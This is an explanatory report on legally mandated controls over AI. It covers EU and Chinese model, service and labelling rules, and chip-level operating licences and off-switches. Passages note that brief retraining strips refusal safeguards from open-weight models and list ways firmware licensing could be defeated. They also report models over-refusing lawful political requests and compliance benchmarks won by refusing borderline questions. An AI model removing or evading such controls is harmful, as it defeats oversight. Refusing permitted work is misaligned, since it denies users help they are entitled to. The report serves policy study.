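# Mandatory built-in controls on AI systems: how they could be enforced and how central control could be abused

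## What a mandatory built-in control is and where it can sit

A mandatory built-in control is a technical feature that the law requires an AI product to contain and that restricts, reports on or can stop the product's use. One example is a filter that blocks certain images. Another would be a chip that slows down unless someone renews its permission to run.

Mandatory built-in controls have moved from research papers into law in under three years. In February 2024 a University of Cambridge news release, *Artificial intelligence*, presented a report in which nineteen experts suggested ways to disable AI chips remotely and to share a "start switch" for risky projects among several parties. The experts called their suggestions exploratory. Since 2 December 2026 the European Union has barred from its market AI systems that readily produce sexual images of real people without their consent and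 lack adequate safeguards against it.

Mandatory built-in controls can fail because users remove them or work around them. Even when they work as intended, they can give whoever operates them a great deal of power over other people's computing. Both problems depend on where in an AI system the control sits.

### Models, chips and signatures

An AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which a computer runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from what the developer wants, adjusts every weight slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of a Californian law on the largest models, similarly defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. Lawmakers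 often gauge a model by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The Californian law applies above 10^26 operations, while the EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, presumes a "systemic risk" above 10^25.

Inference means using the finished model. A user supplies a question or an image, and chips combine it with the model's weights to produce an answer. One inference takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training takes.

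When a developer serves a model online, the weights stay on computers that the developer or its cloud supplier runs, and users only send requests and receive answers. The developer can refuse a request, close an account, or withdraw the model altogether. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, and the developer cannot recall the copies. People who have the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see how they use it, and can train it further to change how it behaves.

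The maker of a chip usually writes its firmware, which is the low-level software that operates the chip. To make sure that the chip accepts only genuine firmware, the maker uses cryptographic keys, which are numbers too long to guess. A signer has a pair of keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a matching public key that it publishes. Applying the private key to a file produces a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. In attestation, a chip signs a statement about its identity or the software it is running, and a remote party checks the signature.

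These parts already work together in commercial products. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 hardware mechanisms, describes how they do so in Nvidia's H100 AI chip. Nvidia fuses keys into each chip at manufacture, the chip verifies the signature on its firmware when it starts, and it can then issue attestation reports for another processor to verify. The commercial purpose was to secure clouds where several customers share machines. A regulator could build on the same parts, although Ansari sees a substantial gap between protecting a cloud customer's data and resisting a state that has the chip in its laboratory.

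### What counts as a mandate

In this report, a mandate is a legal duty to include a built-in control and to maintain it. The duty to maintain it matters as much as the duty to include it, because a provider could otherwise switch off a filter the day after launch.

Many AI laws let developers choose their own safeguards instead of mandating a built-in control. They require developers to show outsiders what they have done by publishing documents, reporting incidents or admitting an auditor. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework of their own design, and requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days (text in AGORA). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, adds a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety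 Law*, 2026). The audit requirement takes effect in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

A mandatory safeguard may use exactly the same code as a voluntary one, but they differ in who may remove it. A company that filters images by choice can loosen the filter whenever it likes, but if the filter is mandatory, the company risks a penalty for doing so.

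Plain bans on sale or use also differ from built-in controls. US export controls on advanced AI chips, in force since October 2022, restrict who may buy them. Ansari points out that these controls rely on someone being able to check where a chip goes and who uses it after the sale, but provide no way to check. A built-in control would stay with the chip after it is sold. Some proposals combine the two, so that a government could withhold a chip's permission to run if the chip were found in a forbidden country.

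### The six layers

The deepest place for a control is the chip itself. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects, and the supply of advanced ones is concentrated. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, estimates that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A circuit in the silicon could block the chip's functions until it receives a signed permission. Whoever holds the signing key would operate the control, whether that is the manufacturer, a government agency or several governments acting jointly. The circuit would be hard to remove. The owner would have to attack the hardware or find a flaw in the design, and the manufacturer could add or omit the circuit only in new chips, not in those already sold. According to Ansari, off-switches in the silicon still need research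 and development.

Firmware is easier to change. The maker can issue updates after sale, so it could add a control to chips already running in data centres, then widen or remove that control with a later update. This gives power over the control to the maker and to any government that can give the maker orders. An owner can try to refuse the update, and one who defeats the signature check or obtains the maker's private key can install firmware without the control.

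A data centre is a building full of such chips, and the company that runs it can control what customers do there. Ansari lists suspending accounts, limiting the number of chips a customer gets and refusing to run unlicensed models, and rates such measures as deployable now, since cloud companies already use them widely. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a stricter version, in which a developer notifies an authority before a large training run and the cloud company confirms the notification before granting access. The Board's brief also mentions equipment that operators could retrofit, such as power meters that detect tampering and sign their own readings, though these would show only how much energy the chips drew, not what they computed. Customers cannot remove these controls, but they can move to a provider in another country. A developer that owns its data centre runs the controls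 itself, so they bind it only as far as outsiders can inspect.

Developers can build controls into the model itself by removing dangerous or illegal material from the training data, or by training the model to refuse certain requests. Nobody has to trigger these controls, because they are part of every copy of the weights. But anyone who holds the weights can alter them. If the model is served online, only the developer or someone who steals the weights can do this, whereas anyone with the skill and hardware to retrain an open-weight model can download and change it.

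The online service around a model can hold more controls. The provider can screen requests before they reach the model, screen answers before they reach the user, look for patterns of abuse across many conversations and shut accounts. The provider runs all these controls and can remove them by changing its own software, while users can only try to get past them. Most of these controls are lost once the weights are public, because someone running the model at home has no reason to filter their own use.

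The last place a control can sit is the output. EU rules that the Commission began to enforce in August 2026 require AI-generated content to carry machine-readable marks (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm William Fry's guide, *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). A mark lets anyone with the means to read it tell that a machine made the content, but it doesn't block anything. The provider applies the mark, and anyone who holds the file afterwards can try to erase it by cropping, re-recording or rewriting. The law partly accounts for this by requiring marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible.

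Controls are much closer to ready at some layers than at others. Ansari judges that most hardware mechanisms authorities could use today either monitor computing or rely on administrative action by a company or regulator, while mechanisms that would act inside the chip remain undeveloped. Today's mandates therefore apply mostly to models, services and outputs, the layers where someone with the model weights or the output file can undo the most.

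### Enforcement by threat and enforcement by design

A speed limit relies on police and fines to keep a lorry below a certain speed, while a speed limiter is a device in the engine that stops the lorry from going faster. The same distinction applies to built-in controls on AI systems. Under enforcement by threat, a person can break the rule but risks being caught by inspectors and penalised by the courts. Under enforcement by design, the system is built so that it does not run unless it complies, or does not perform the forbidden act.

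The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, looks like a clear case of enforcement by threat. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announces enforcement by national authorities and the EU's AI Office, a complaint tool, private lawsuits, and fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission also wrote to Google, Apple and Meta, under a separate law on online platforms, to ask how they keep such apps from spreading through their services.

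Part of the ban works as a mandate for built-in safeguards. The article, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces from the official journal, forbids providers from marketing two kinds of system. The first is a system whose purpose is to make such images or child sexual abuse material, which is banned outright. The second is a system built for something else that lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" and from which users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images "without requiring significant technical modification". A general image generator therefore stays legal on condition that it contains safeguards.

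Regulators have left the choice of technique open. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mentions measures such as data cleaning, refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. It treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. William Fry infers that a provider relying on contract terms alone would struggle to meet this standard. When a compliant generator's filter blocks a user's request, that is enforcement by design, but the provider is subject to enforcement by threat, since nothing physically prevents it from launching without a filter.

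This arrangement is harder to apply to open-weight models. Providers that keep control through a platform can follow up reports of misuse. For others, such as those that make open-source releases, the preamble requires only corrective measures that are reasonable given how they released the system. Much will depend on what amount of retraining counts as a "significant technical modification". The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

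A control built into a chip can take effect without an inspector's visit or a court ruling. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND, a US research organisation, in which an AI chip drops to 1% of its computing performance when its operating licence, a signed permission with an expiry date, runs out. Intel has sold processors on a related principle, with features that stay locked until the customer pays.

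The scheme still relies on the threat of penalties. A manufacturer has little reason to build in a mechanism that makes its product less attractive, so a law would have to compel it, with penalties for refusing. Owners who tamper with the mechanism would presumably face penalties too. The chip checks only a signature and a date, so it cannot judge whether its owner is designing a weapon or a vaccine. An official or a company makes that judgement when deciding whether to renew, and the chip carries out the decision.

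The main difference between the two cases is that an unlawful image generator keeps running until a regulator acts, while a chip slows down unless a licence office renews its licence. The chip slows down whether the office has made a considered refusal, has a backlog or holds a grudge. A company that faces a fine can usually argue its case before it pays, but the owner of an unlicensed chip would have to do so while its machines sat idle. This makes enforcement by design more attractive against an evasive user but more dangerous under a bad licensor, so a mandate that relies on it needs stronger limits on the licensor than an ordinary fine requires on the regulator.

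### Four questions to ask of any control

Controls as different as an image filter and a chip licence can be compared by asking who writes the rule, who can change it, who can trigger the control, and who can check that it was used properly.

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, wrote the nudification ban. Changing its text takes another act of legislation, but what counts as an adequate filter will shift with the state of the art and the Commission's guidelines. Providers run the filters. Authorities and courts can examine whether the filters are good enough, and people who suffer harm can complain. A filter that blocks too much is harder to catch, because the ban imposes penalties only for images that get through.

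For a chip licence, most of the answers are still open. A legislature might write the rule and leave an agency to set the conditions for renewal, and the maker could alter part of the mechanism through firmware. The keyholder, the person or body whose cryptographic approval the chip requires, could trigger it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board argues that rival states would need to audit the hardware and software together before they could trust that it contained no "backdoors" (hidden ways in). That audit would show what the chip can do. To judge whether a keyholder had a proper reason for refusing a renewal, someone outside the licence office would also need a record of the refusal, and they would need the authority to overturn it.

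## Controls in models and online services

Software controls are easier to inspect than a chip licence, because an ordinary user account is often enough to test them. How much a test proves depends on how the control works.

### How each control works and what an inspector could test

A newly trained language model continues whatever text it receives, including a request for something harmful. To teach it to refuse, the developer collects requests it should turn down, writes suitable refusals, and trains the model on them until it produces similar ones. Many developers also have people or another model compare pairs of answers, then train the model towards the better ones. The training data also needs to include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, since the model may otherwise learn to refuse anything containing an alarming word. The resulting tendency to refuse is spread across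 the model's weights, and there is no list of forbidden subjects to read, so an inspector has to test the model with questions and count how often it refuses those it should refuse and those it should answer. Asking the same question in different words shows whether the refusals depend on phrasing.

Refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, whereas data filtering tries to keep it out. Before training, the developer searches the training documents for keywords, runs them through a classifier (usually a smaller model that sorts text into categories), deletes what these tools flag, and has people check samples. An outsider can test the finished model on the forbidden subject, but a low score has several possible explanations. An inspector needs samples of the training data to check the filtering itself.

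Classifiers also screen requests and answers while a service is running. The provider chooses how strict they are. A stricter setting misses less harmful material but blocks more innocent users, including researchers. An inspector can measure both kinds of error by submitting examples whose correct treatment is known. The inspector has to repeat the test often, because the provider can change the setting without retraining the model.

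Account restrictions deal with behaviour that no single message reveals. Someone might split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces, and only a review of the whole account would show the pattern. An inspector could open a test account, break the rules repeatedly and see whether the provider suspends it. This test would not show whether a suspended user can come back under another name.

A provider can label AI output with a visible notice, a record in the file's metadata (the descriptive data stored with the content), or a watermark, which is a pattern in the pixels, sound or choice of words that software can detect. Metadata is simple to read but disappears when someone takes a screenshot. An inspector can test a label by generating files and looking for the mark, then cropping, compressing and converting the files and looking again. The inspector also needs to test the detector on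 human-made work, since a false alarm could discredit a genuine photograph.

### China's registration and test requirements

China requires all five of these controls in some form, and it has enforced its rules long enough to show how a software mandate works in practice. It regulates AI mostly through administrative rules, issuing a new set for each generation of the technology. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a general AI law had been in the government's legislative plan since 2023 but had not passed. The main rules for chatbots and image generators, the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a security assessment before public release and content consistent with "core socialist values". According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), the measures cover services offered to the public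 in mainland China but not internal research.

In China, a provider whose AI service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file it with the internet regulator before launch. A company that only connects its app to a model already on file follows a lighter procedure and registers with the regulator's local office. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had been filed and 955 apps registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Each product must display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number. This rule is easy to enforce because anyone can see whether the number is missing. Huawei's app store now checks for filings and labels, according to *中央网信办专项行动* (2026), iFeng's repost of a statement by the regulator.

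The detailed tests are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard lists 31 risks, and whoever carries out the assessment builds banks of test questions around them. The main bank must contain at least 2,000 questions. Two smaller banks must contain at least 500 each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The assessor updates all three banks at least monthly and draws samples from them.

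| What the assessor tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data | 96% free of illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type of data | 98% free of such content |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
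| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The standard also bars developers from collecting data from a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or unhealthy. Its recommended method for the keyword filter calls for at least 10,000 terms and weekly updates. Providers must monitor what users type and announce a rule that repeated illegal or unhealthy inputs lead to measures such as suspension. By contrast, the EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose their usage policies but not to enforce them, according to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024).

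The 5% limit on wrongful refusals is a strength of the Chinese tests. Without it, a provider could pass by having its model refuse almost everything. The EU's nudification ban has no comparable limit. The bank of questions that models are expected to answer must include some on China's system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model cannot pass by avoiding China. But this part of the assessment counts only refusals, and reciting the official account of an event does not count as one.

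The standard sets numerical requirements, but how strictly it binds companies is less clear. The "T" in its name marks it as a recommended standard, although *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, treats it as a requirement for providers. The standard's introduction describes it as support for filing and evaluation. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce its more stringent parts, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies. Several of those companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped draft it, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

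The regulator does act against products that skip the process. In the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2026, it dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, and took down nine open-source datasets, according to iFeng. These are the regulator's own counts, and they don't show how many violations it missed. Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) describes a company in Jiangsu that ran two websites relaying users' questions to several developers' models without a security assessment. The company received a warning and an order to correct the problem. Such relays are a weak point in a registration system because they can connect users to models that nobody has filed.

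### The same controls as censorship

Some of the standard's 31 risks, such as promoting terrorism or exposing personal information, would appear on almost any country's list. Others are risks to the state, such as "harming the national image" and undermining "social stability". Another entry covers any other content that Chinese law prohibits, so the list can grow without anyone amending the standard. CSET's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications (Draft for Feedback)* comments that, in a draft companion standard for people who label training data, safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

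A provider can use the same controls for safety and for censorship. A classifier that detects instructions for making a weapon can also detect calls for a labor strike if the provider trains it on examples of both. Refusal training works the same way for either subject. The difference lies in who draws up the list of banned subjects and whether anyone can challenge it. Outsiders can sometimes count deleted posts on social media, but censorship by an AI model is harder for them to observe because only the user who made the request sees the refusal.

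Researchers therefore have to make the requests themselves. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful test so far. The researchers wrote three versions of each request for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place. Only the city names and the word for the government changed. Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of those about the foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about the invented place. Kimi supplied a practical plan when asked to help organise a petition in a Canadian city, but pointed the user to official channels when the same request named Chinese cities.

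The refusals followed a pattern political scientists had already found on Chinese social media, where censors suppress attempts to organise people more than they suppress complaints. The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests that involved mobilising others, compared with 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused 53.7% even when the mobilisation supported the government. But they also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, which is broader than the pattern predicts. The models could generally distinguish such criticism from mobilisation. When the researchers asked them to classify it instead of helping with it, the three models that completed the task labelled it correctly 95.2% of the time.

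Liu and colleagues say their experiment cannot show that regulation caused the pattern. Chinese models differ from American ones in their training data and design as well as in the law that applies to them. The four American models in the study also refused more requests about China, 22.9% compared with none about the foreign democracy. Developers' caution could plausibly explain the much larger Chinese figure, since a company risks more by letting through a forbidden answer than by disappointing a user. The standard's limit on wrongful refusals should discourage such caution. If assessors put requests like these in the bank of questions that models should answer, models that refused most of them would fail, so the bank presumably contains few.

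Counting only refusals can also miss deflections, such as heavily qualified replies or advice to use official channels. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, outright refusals depended less on whether the request concerned China, but 23% of the political answers were deflections, compared with 2% in English. An inspector who looked only for refusals would have recorded many of these deflections as help.

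A model's overall refusal rate can hide a concentration of refusals on particular subjects. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked several models from July to September 2025 and found that DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, between OpenAI's GPT-5 at 1.2% and GPT-4.1 at 3.9%. But when the researchers sorted DeepSeek's refusals by subject, politically sensitive topics about China ranked first.

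An apparent refusal may also reflect a lack of knowledge rather than a built-in control. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures, and some apparent refusals were models saying that they did not know the person. The paper also found very high refusal rates for two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, when the questions were in Russian, so such controls may not be limited to China.

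*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) tested various models on 2,303 questions and found that the most compliant ones got their scores by refusing ambiguous or borderline questions. A mandate that rewards compliance without a good test for overblocking will tend to produce models like these, whatever its subject.

### Labelling duties in China and the EU

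China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must add visible labels to AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and put hidden ones in the metadata. The hidden label identifies the content as AI-generated and records the provider's name or code and a number for the item. A compulsory standard, GB 45438-2025, accompanies the rules, as Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI generated content* reports. The rules also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools for doing so, according to Rahmat Lim's *China further regulates AI-generated content*.

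Enforcement has covered both large and small companies. In April 2026 the regulator found labelling failures in a video editor, a companion chatbot and an image and video generator from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地網信部門查處多款字節AI產品，涉未落實生成合成內容標識要求* (2026) lists the measures as a summons, a correction order, a warning and discipline for the staff responsible. The authorities imposed a harsher penalty on a small company in Sichuan that had left both kinds of label off its chatbot and image generator. They ordered the product offline, though Xinhua adds that the company had also failed to carry out a required security assessment.

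The EU's marking duty is narrower. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to make AI-generated content detectable by machine. The duty to disclose visibly falls mostly on whoever publishes the content, and mainly covers deepfakes and text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Mondaq's *Yes, August 2 Still Matters* describes lighter treatment for evidently artistic or satirical deepfakes and an exemption for text that has had human review or editorial control.

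The 2026 Digital Omnibus, the law that postponed many of the AI Act's other duties, left most of this timetable unchanged. Systems that entered the market from 2 August 2026 had to mark their output immediately, and the extra time for older systems ran out on 2 December. National authorities enforce the duty, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*. That is less than half the maximum for breaking the nudification ban. The authorities' powers began on 2 August, which was also the deadline for member states to set up the authorities. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that enforcement in practice can start only once a country has done so. The Omnibus also gave the EU's AI Office new enforcement powers.

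Many companies with this duty have never trained a model. According to Data Protection Report, it applies to any organisation that puts its own name on a system that creates content, including an in-house chatbot, and most will depend on their model supplier for the marking. In June 2026 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice with practical steps for compliance. Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026). A provider that doesn't follow it will probably have to explain why its own method is as good.

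China examines many services before the public can use them, while the EU lets a provider launch a generator without prior approval and penalises the provider if the marks are missing. Examination before launch catches problems before they spread, but it gives the regulator influence over every significant public service, including, in China, over political content.

### What changes when the weights are public

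These controls assume that someone identifiable is running the model. People who run downloaded weights avoid the provider's classifiers and account restrictions, as well as any label that separate software adds to the output. The Chinese standard tries to address part of this problem with rules for models that run on phones and other devices. The provider must activate the service through official channels and include a security module that filters output by keyword, keeps logs and receives updates when the device is online. This can work for a finished app, but not for someone who downloads the bare weights and never installs the module. To cover models outside the data centre, a software mandate would need to put a filter and a log on the user's own device.

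Refusal training is stored in a model's weights, but further training can undo it. The underlying knowledge is still there, so the model doesn't have to learn anything new. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a small amount of retraining can remove such safeguards within minutes. Gomes adds that closed models are also vulnerable if their developers let customers retrain them through an online service. In that case, the developer can still inspect the customer's training data and close the account.

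Current law is poorly suited to this. Gomes explains that under the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant, and stripping out safeguards takes too little computing power to count. Under the nudification ban, however, if quick retraining is not a significant modification, the original developer may be in breach for publishing a model whose safeguards are so easy to remove. A regulator could then hold the developer responsible for a change made by a stranger who has no duties as a provider.

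Political restrictions can also be built into the weights that users download, and many users will never remove them. Liu and colleagues included two small open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, which together refused 36.8% of requests about China and 22.2% of those about the foreign democracy. Two models are thin evidence, but the results suggest that a rule built into the weights may continue to affect users who don't know it is there, in countries where it has no legal force, while failing to stop anyone determined to remove it.

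Gomes concludes that governments should move controls into the hardware that runs the models. Developers could also make the weights less useful for harm by filtering the training data, so that the model has no hidden knowledge for retraining to restore.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, after filtering out text related to biological threats. Then they tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on such text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this training, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards added after training. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The main weakness was that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied with the question,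 for instance through a search tool. The models were also small by current standards, and a larger one might infer more of the missing material.

Filtering may also work less well for some subjects than others. Breaking into software draws on the same skills as writing and repairing it, so a developer that filtered out those skills would make its product much less useful. Knowledge about particular pathogens is probably easier to separate from the rest of biology, though some overlap is likely there too.

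A regulator that wanted to mandate training-data filtering for an open-weight model would have to test the model before the developer publishes the weights. The test would have to be more demanding than China's question banks. It would involve retraining the model on the filtered-out material, giving it search tools, and measuring its capabilities in absolute terms. Comparing it with an unfiltered version of the same model would not be enough, because a new model could be safer than its unfiltered version and still more dangerous than the model it replaces.

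## Controls in AI chips: attestation, operating licences and usage limits

Retraining can remove a model's refusals, but it doesn't change the chip that runs the model, which is the main reason for putting controls into hardware. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a research organisation in Washington, introduced the idea as "on-chip governance mechanisms" and saw enforcing export controls as a promising early use. Apple's iPhones and MacBooks already contain a similar mechanism, a security module called the Secure Enclave, which lets only genuine firmware and operating systems run on the device. In a second 2024 report, CNAS points out that this helps to deter theft.

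Attestation is the mildest chip control because it only produces evidence, without blocking any use of the chip. When a developer trains a model, keys inside the processors can sign a record of the software and data loaded for the job, and an auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were working on products of this kind. But a developer could do forbidden training with other software and never present a record of it. To prevent that, the chip has to stop or slow down when some condition is not met. The condition designers have worked out in most detail is a valid operating licence.

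### How an offline operating licence works

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a licence cycle that works like this:

1. The chip starts up with a usage allowance of zero and generates a random number that it will use only once.
2. The chip's owner passes the number to the keyholder.
3. If the keyholder approves, it uses its private key to sign the number together with a usage allowance. The signed file is the licence.
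4. The owner loads the licence into the chip, which checks the signature against a stored copy of the keyholder's public key and confirms that the number is the one it generated.
5. If both checks succeed, the chip adds the new amount to its allowance and starts work. Each operation lowers the allowance by one.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops until the owner loads another licence.

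The one-time number stops an owner from loading the same licence again every week. The chip stores only the public key, so someone who dissects it finds nothing that would help to forge a licence. The licence is a small file that the owner can carry on a memory stick into a data centre with no internet connection, which is why the scheme is usually called offline licensing.

Designers can measure the allowance in different units. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) uses clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, and gives an example licence for 10^15 of them. Nvidia's older A100 chip, running at 1.41 billion cycles a second, would use that up in a little over eight days. Counting cycles measures how long the chip has been running, whatever it is working on.

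The keyholder can also attach conditions before it signs, and more specific conditions require it to know more about the user. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which credits the licensing idea to RAND researchers, describes a variant in which chips periodically submit certificates accounting for their use and lose functions unless they receive an acknowledgement. The strictest version requires approval of each job before it runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as moderately feasible within two to five years, but cautions that the approving body may need substantial access to the developer's algorithms. A licence office can disable smuggled chips without knowing what other chips compute, but it has to examine the research being done if it wants to stop a certain kind.

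### Permission by default and permission by renewal

A remote off-switch can work by sending the chip a stop order, but the owner controls what reaches the chip and may be able to block the order just by unplugging a cable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely is to refuse to renew an expiring licence. If the owner unplugs the cable then, the chip keeps working only until the allowance in its current licence runs out.

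A keyholder can stop a chip that needs a renewed licence by doing nothing, whereas stopping a chip that runs by default requires someone to decide to stop it, issue an order and get that order to the right machine. The keyholder who withholds renewal doesn't need to know where the chip is, and the owner may never receive a decision to appeal against. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this kind of control as an advantage, a "pause button" with which governments could halt the most computing-intensive AI development after the chips are in use.

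Licences can also lapse by accident. The threats Petrie lists include a broken connection to the licence office and the destruction of every copy of the signing key, which would disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backup keys in several places and issuing licences that last for days, to allow time to restore contact by satellite or deliver licences by hand.

The length of a licence determines how quickly the keyholder can stop a chip and how long the owner can keep using it if the keyholder stops issuing licences. With three-month licences, as Petrie and Aarne point out, an owner could ignore a new rule for three months, but very frequent renewals would burden operators. They would also burden the licence office. One of Petrie's calculations assumes a million chips, each with a thousand circuits that need their own licence twice a day. The office would then have to sign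 two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Software would have to grant nearly all of them, so an error or a quiet change in that software could stop a great many chips before any official had reviewed a case.

A chip need not stop working entirely when its licence lapses. Petrie and colleagues propose a "baseline ruleset" of computations that the chip will always perform, such as work on small clusters or the use of models that authorities have already signed as safe. They compare it to a bill of rights. However, nobody can force owners to install corrections to the ruleset, so a loophole in it would stay open. It is also difficult to decide how much the ruleset should allow, because a generous one weakens the control and a very limited one leaves the owner little better off than if the chip stopped completely.

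The hardware could also limit how much the keyholder can authorise. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes licences with a budget and an expiry date, and a maximum built into the chip that no licence can exceed. Below that maximum, the paper says, governance authority rests with the licence-signing key.

### Licensing through firmware

The quickest way to introduce operating licences would be to update the firmware of chips that customers already have. Petrie's 2024 design replaces the one-time number, where possible, with two identifiers, one for the chip and one for the licence. At start-up, the firmware searches the chip's memory for a licence that names this chip, has a higher number than any licence used before, and carries the regulator's signature. It then records the licence number, adds the allowance to a meter and lets the chip work. Without such a licence, the chip does no computing.

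This design can only turn a chip on or off. Petrie expects it to be simpler than the restrictions on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because those had to distinguish one kind of work from another. This simplicity also protects the user's privacy, since the regulator learns only which chip needs a licence and whatever the application form requires, such as the owner's name, the location and the purpose.

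The regulator needs attestation to confirm that the owner has installed the new firmware and cannot go back to an older version that lacks the meter. Chips with rollback protection store a minimum version number that can only rise, and the chip could sign a statement of that number. Petrie also proposes that regulators ask for signed proof that an owner has used up earlier licences, so that owners cannot stockpile them in case approvals stop.

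Existing chips may have little room to record used licences. The safest place for these records is a memory made of tiny fuses that the chip can blow but never restore, and Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits there. If each licence uses one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and a five-year working life could receive a new licence only about every 18 days. With 20 spare bits, each licence would have to last about three months, so the regulator could need up to three months to stop the chip. For chips without suitable memory, Petrie proposes using the one-time number instead, which requires a new request at every start-up.

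The weakest point is the signature check on the firmware. If the manufacturer releases a version with a flaw in the licensing code, owners who have not updated past it can exploit the flaw indefinitely. As with any firmware control, a stolen signing key or a bribed employee of the manufacturer would also defeat the scheme. Physical attacks on the check are possible, though Petrie expects them to be hard to repeat across thousands of chips.

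### Embedded off-switches

Petrie's 2025 paper proposes removing this single point of failure by building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into the chip, each running the licence cycle independently. Each block would also do a minor job that the chip cannot work without, such as adding numbers or routing data, and would stop doing it when its allowance ran out. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without disrupting those jobs.

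The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie allows 40,000 for a whole block. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need 400 million transistors, equivalent to about 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is a tight budget once designers add protection against physical attacks, judging by the cost of such protection in smartcards and payment terminals. But even blocks of twice the size would take up only 1% of the chip, so space is unlikely to prevent this design. It would be harder to fit thousands of extra circuits into a chip's layout without slowing it down, and to make sure that a faulty block doesn't stop a customer's work.

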